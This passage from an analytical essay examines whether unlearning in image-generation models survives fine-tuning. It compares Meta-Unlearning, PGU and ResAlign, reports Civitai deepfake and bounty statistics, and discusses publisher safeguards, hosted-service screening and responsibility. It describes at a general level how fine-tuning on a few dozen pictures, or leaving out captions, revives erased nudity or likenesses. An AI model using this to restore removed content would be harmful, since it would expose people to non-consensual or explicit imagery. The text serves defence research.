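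Suppose a model has two weights. An attacker who wants the removed content back follows the gradient $a=(1,0)$, which involves only the first weight. A legitimate task has the gradient $b=(0.6,0.8)$, which has the same length but involves both weights. The inner product $a^\top b$ is $0.6$, so a small step of size $\tau$ on the legitimate task lowers the attacker's loss by about $0.6\tau$. The legitimate task therefore restores the removed content about 60% as fast as a direct attack.

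Freezing the first weight would stop this. The legitimate task would then have only $(0,0.8)$ to follow, and a step would lower its own loss by $0.64\tau$ instead of $\tau$. With an overlap of $c$, the user loses a share $c^2$ of the initial progress:

| Overlap | Speed of revival without the block, relative to a direct attack | Legitimate progress left with the block |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 99% |
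| 0.6 | 60% | 64% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 19% |

To use invented numbers, the block would barely affect learning from dog photographs if their overlap with nudity were 0.1, but it would prevent most learning from life drawing if that overlap were 0.9. A real network may have other routes to the same skill, so the block could prevent less learning than in this example. However, a developer who releases weights can't freeze any of them and can only choose starting weights from which the removed content is hard to learn, which is less precise.

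### Whether self-destruction hits legitimate users

Meta-Unlearning is designed to make an attack damage the model's related harmless abilities. Aladawi and colleagues object that this self-destruction "cannot distinguish malicious from legitimate adaptation". Gao and colleagues report that the damage does not occur when the user trains on benign data.

Both could be right. In the example above, suppose the loss on retained content has the gradient $(-0.5,1)$, so that an attacker's step of 0.1 raises that loss by 0.05. A step of the same size on the legitimate task, with an overlap of 0.6, *lowers* it by 0.05, because the change in the second weight reduces the loss by more than the change in the first increases it. With an overlap of 0.1, the loss falls by about 0.09. With an overlap of 0.9, it rises very slightly, so the legitimate user triggers some of the damage meant for the attacker.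 Self-destruction can therefore separate tasks that move the weights in different directions, but it can't separate users by their intentions, and it may fail for honest work close to the removed content.

The clean data that Gao and colleagues used were not close to the unlearned concept. They fine-tuned SDXL for 100 steps on pictures generated from five prompts, for a dog, a cat, a desk, a house and a tree, none of which mentions a person. They show sample pictures as evidence that the model still worked normally, but give no score. The test also involved very little learning, since SDXL can already draw cats and desks. It is some evidence that harmless training doesn't wreck the model, but little evidence on whether a user can teach the model something new.

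A better test would fine-tune defended and undefended models on portraits or swimwear and compare how well each learned them. The defended model might do worse, because a single step of *harmful* training removed all human features from its picture for "woman". Nobody knows whether a step of training on photographs of clothed women would do the same.

The clean runs do provide useful evidence about revival. These are the nudity scores on Stable Diffusion 1.4, in percent, before and after 300 steps on the same five subjects:

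| Base method | Without Meta-Unlearning | With Meta-Unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| ESD-u-1 | 6.34 → 14.79 | 0.00 → 4.23 |
| ESD-u-3 | 3.52 → 6.34 | 0.00 → 2.82 |
| ESD-f-3 | 6.34 → 14.79 | 0.00 → 5.63 |
| SDD | 1.41 → 18.31 | 0.00 → 7.75 |
| UCE | 16.90 → 26.76 | 1.41 → 4.23 |
| RECE | 4.93 → 7.75 | 4.23 → 5.63 |

Even fine-tuning on pictures of desks and trees brought back some nudity in every model. UCE's rise of ten points is surprising because it held up well in other benign tests, though it had also left more nudity in the model before fine-tuning. With Meta-Unlearning, the average rise was 4.1 points, about half the 8.2 points without it. So a defence that simulates only malicious fine-tuning can still help an ordinary user, at least when the user's pictures are far from the removed content.

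Aladawi and colleagues base their objection on how the objective works, but their comparison with Meta-Unlearning measures only how much of the erased concept returns. Their own method, PGU, has a version of the same problem. They warn that a high $\gamma$ blocks so many directions that it impedes "any meaningful fine-tuning". This would affect users only if a fine-tuning service also projected their gradients. To protect the erasure of golf balls, such a service would remove updates that change how the network responds to pearls and eggs, so a jeweller's fine-tuning on pearls would have little effect.

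### Personalising a ResAlign model

Li and colleagues tested ResAlign on tasks that real users do. They fine-tuned the protected model and the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 in the same four ways, to learn a particular dog, artworks from the ArtBench collection, Pokémon and people's faces. ResAlign's training had not simulated two of the methods, SVDiff and Custom Diffusion. CLIP-T measures how well the generated pictures match their prompts. CLIP-I and DINO measure how closely they resemble the reference pictures, and DINO is usually more sensitive to the details of an individual subject. Each cell gives the unedited model's score first and ResAlign's second.

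| Method and data | Inappropriate rate | CLIP-T | CLIP-I | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamBooth, dog | 0.3645 / 0.0021 | 0.267 / 0.263 | 0.953 / 0.947 | 0.876 / 0.861 |
| Custom Diffusion, ArtBench | 0.3416 / 0.0011 | 0.267 / 0.270 | 0.602 / 0.617 | 0.161 / 0.179 |
| LoRA, Pokémon | 0.3269 / 0.0032 | 0.318 / 0.318 | 0.654 / 0.651 | 0.455 / 0.433 |
| SVDiff, faces | 0.3244 / 0.0050 | 0.249 / 0.245 | 0.611 / 0.583 | 0.567 / 0.551 |

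This is the best evidence so far that a model can resist revival and stay adaptable. No quality score fell by more than 5%, and all three rose for the artworks. The inappropriate rates correspond to one to five flagged pictures per run, compared with about 64 after training on the more varied DiffusionDB pictures.

It would help to know each model's CLIP-I score before fine-tuning. Any two pictures of dogs look somewhat alike, so a model that had learned nothing might still get a fairly high score. Without that baseline, a small difference between the final scores could hide a larger difference in how much the two models learned.

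The tasks are also mostly remote from nudity. Faces are probably the closest, and they had the largest fall in CLIP-I and the highest inappropriate rate. This is consistent with overlap with the removed content making a difference, but each dataset used a different fine-tuning method, so SVDiff, the method used for faces, could equally be the cause. Faces also don't test the hard cases, which involve bodies. A fashion designer would want to know whether fine-tuning can repair the distorted bodies that ResAlign sometimes produces, and whether repairing them brings the nudity back.

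### Harmful pictures in a harmless dataset

Contaminated data make the problem harder, because the user wants the model to learn most of the pictures but not the rest. Li and colleagues mixed increasing proportions of explicit pictures into their two benign datasets, and with every method the model became more harmful as the proportion rose. Once 20% of the pictures were explicit, most of the older methods had an inappropriate rate close to the unedited model's. ResAlign's rate stayed well below theirs at every proportion.

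At their default of 200 steps with one picture per step, 20% contamination means about 40 steps on explicit pictures. A user who had scraped a dataset from the web could reach that level of contamination by accident. The results measure harmfulness, not how well the model learned the harmless 80%, so a defence could score well by making the model learn less from every picture.

Li and colleagues do not expect any defence to withstand fine-tuning on harmful data completely. They argue that an attacker can treat recovering removed content as a new learning task, and that diffusion models are good at learning new things from a few examples. The personalisation tests check whether a defence preserves this same ability.

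A model's ability to learn new concepts puts a rough limit on what unlearning can achieve. If a model has lost every trace of a celebrity's face but can still learn a stranger's face from 20 photographs, an attacker can teach it the celebrity's face from 20 photographs too. To do better, a defence would have to make that one face harder to learn than all others. IMMA and similar methods attempt something like this for painters' styles, but they lost much of their protection when the attacker merely left the painter's name out of the captions.

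Nudity is a wider category than one face, so a model should need more pictures to learn it from nothing, and the limit on how much effort a defence can demand of an attacker may be higher. But that limit can't be much higher than the effort of teaching the model another subject of similar breadth. Li and colleagues reply that making attacks harder is still worthwhile, and that most real fine-tuning is benign anyway.

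### How people adapt released models

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) examined adapted image models on Hugging Face and Civitai, two sites where people share them. The study labelled 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux by name and description, excluding those with few downloads. About 14% were for depicting an identifiable real person and 4% were for sexual content, with some overlap. The remaining 84% were for neither, so a defence that hindered all fine-tuning would mostly hinder people with other purposes.

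That share is probably too generous, since uploaders have reasons to hide what a model is for. It also varies widely by base model. Real people were the subject of 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants but 35% of the Flux variants on Civitai.

In a separate count, Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 models on Civitai tagged "Celebrity", which users had downloaded 14.9 million times. At least 80% were LoRAs. In the labelled sample, 96% of the models of real people depicted women. Some uploaders reported using as few as 20 pictures, and one tutorial promised a result in 15 minutes on a single graphics card. Even perfect erasure of one person's face may therefore delay an attacker by no more than 15 minutes.

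People who don't want to do the training can pay someone else. Civitai let users post "bounties", paid requests for models or pictures. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025. About 62% asked for a LoRA. Adult content accounted for 48% of requests and fictional characters for another 30%. The average payment for an adult request was $6, excluding any payments made outside the site.

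These requests don't divide neatly into malicious and legitimate ones. The adult category includes partial nudity and graphic violence, much of which is lawful. The person who commissions a LoRA of a cartoon character sees it as fan art, while a company that had the character erased sees it as infringement. Consent is even harder to judge. In three requests for pictures of a real person, the requester claimed to be that person. In a fourth, the requester said the woman in the photographs was his wife, but only after other users had questioned the request. Ghosh and colleagues point out that nobody could verify such claims. Photographs used with a woman's consent can be identical to photographs used without it, in which case they produce identical gradients and no choice of released weights could separate the two cases.

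These two studies show that adapting image models is common and takes few resources, and that much of the demand is for content that publishers try to remove. Neither study measured revival, and many of the models involved probably never went through unlearning. In *Open Models, Open Risks*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) also list unsafe derivatives as a source of risk separate from hostile prompts, and criticise safety research for concentrating on a few well-known models.

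### What publishers say about fine-tuning

Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes the protections in the company's FLUX.2 models. The company filtered nudity out of the training data, suppressed certain concepts by further training, and hired an outside firm to test the models with nearly 4,000 prompts and image-editing requests. The further training reduced failures by 77% to 98%. The company acknowledges that the evaluation "could not directly measure" robustness to fine-tuning or LoRAs, but it still expects its safeguards to be harder to get around than those of other models.

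That expectation is more plausible for the filtered data than for the suppression, since the filtered language model that Rosati and colleagues tested resisted fine-tuning longer than the unlearned ones. As a first test of the suppression, the company could train the model for a few hundred steps on ordinary portraits and then repeat its prompts for adult nudity. This would need little compute and no illegal material.

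Other publishers use similar layers of safeguards. Stability AI's *Annual Integrity Transparency Report* mentions fine-tuning and "safety LoRAs" before release, and filters on its hosted service. Users can leave out a safety LoRA that ships separately, and later training can alter one merged into the released weights, like any other part of the model.

The licence is another layer of defence. According to the model card for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-dev*, anyone who runs the model must filter its images or review them by hand, and the company may randomly check that known deployers do so. Unlike unlearning, an output filter works regardless of why the nudity came back. It also doesn't restrict fine-tuning, but it works only while the deployer keeps it on. Black Forest Labs released two of its smallest FLUX.2 models under Apache 2.0, a general open-source licence that doesn't require filtering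 or review, and it expects the small models to be the ones most people run on their own machines.

### What a hosted service can do

A provider that does the fine-tuning itself can ask for information that isn't in the gradient, such as who the customer is, what the model is for and whether the person in the photographs has consented. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that model-sharing sites should require evidence of consent, and a fine-tuning service could require it before training starts.

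The provider can also screen the pictures, although screening is imperfect. Suppose a customer uploads 1,000 pictures, of which 200 are unsafe, and the screen has the same error rates as the detectors in the SPQR benchmark, which miss 11% of harmful pictures and flag 10% of harmless ones. The screen would leave 742 pictures, 22 of them unsafe, so the unsafe share would fall from 20% to 3%. It would also remove 80 harmless pictures, and would probably remove many more from a swimwear catalogue.

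Screening does not prevent benign revival, since the data are already clean, so the provider has to test the finished model. If a test of 300 pictures shows no nudity, the true rate could still be about 1%, or 100 pictures a day in an app that makes 10,000. The provider would therefore want a large test, with prompts like the ones customers will use, and a filter on the output.

If the test fails, the provider can reapply the unlearning, as McKinney and colleagues did with a stored update for language models. This brings back the overlap problem, because an update that pushes the model away from nudity may also undo part of what the customer just taught it about bodies. But the provider can test the model on both the removed content and the customer's subject, then try a weaker update, or refuse the job and refund the customer. The publisher of an open-weight model can't do this, because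 it has to choose one compromise before knowing any user's task.

Some customers may not need fine-tuning, since FLUX.2 can copy a character, object or style from reference pictures without further training. A hosted service could offer this and keep the weights fixed, which would prevent customers from reviving unlearned concepts through training. Misuse would still be possible because a reference picture can show someone who never agreed to its use, and Black Forest Labs had its models tested for this kind of misuse.

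Sites that share models can't control how people train them, but they can control what they host. Civitai's record suggests that a rule alone doesn't achieve much. The site prohibited bounties for real people's likenesses in August 2024, but Ghosh and colleagues still found some afterwards. Its notice about real people's rights appeared on 86% of the non-sexual requests for deepfakes but only 58% of the sexual ones. In May 2025 Civitai committed to removing all deepfakes of identifiable people, which the Oxford Internet Institute welcomed in *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025).

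### Who is responsible when a harmless update restores removed content

Suppose a small firm that makes children's books downloads a model whose developer says it has removed nudity. The firm trains the model on 100 of its own drawings and puts it in an app, and a child gets a nude picture, though nobody intended this. Nudity returned after benign fine-tuning of a model unlearned with AdvUnlearn, which suggests that the firm could have learned almost nothing about its own app from a low rate of nude images at release.

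The developer seems mostly responsible for that false confidence. Researchers have reported benign revival in image models since 2024, so a developer can foresee it. The developer also has the test prompts and knows which content it removed, and one round of tests before release would serve everyone who downloads the model. At the least, the developer should say whether the removal has survived any fine-tuning, and on what data.

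The firm is still responsible for what its app shows to children. Only the firm has the final model, and it could have tested that model or added a filter. The FLUX.2 [dev] licence places roughly this duty on deployers. The duty is fair for a company with engineers and customers, if someone has warned it of the risk. It is less reasonable for a hobbyist, who has no reason to suspect that training on drawings of rabbits could affect whether a model generates nudity. Ghosh and colleagues raise a related complaint about Civitai, where users must make ethical judgements without the tools or authority to make them well.

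A filter may be enough for nudity, but it isn't enough for someone who had a legal right to have their photographs removed. If that person's face comes back after a user trains the model on pictures of other people, the developer should be responsible, because the training only exposed information that the developer never deleted. If the user's dataset contained the person's photographs, even by accident, the user taught the model the face and should be responsible for that. It's often hard to tell which happened. A hosted provider could keep the training data and check. With an open-weight model, the user may be the only one who has the data, and may have deleted it long before anyone complains.
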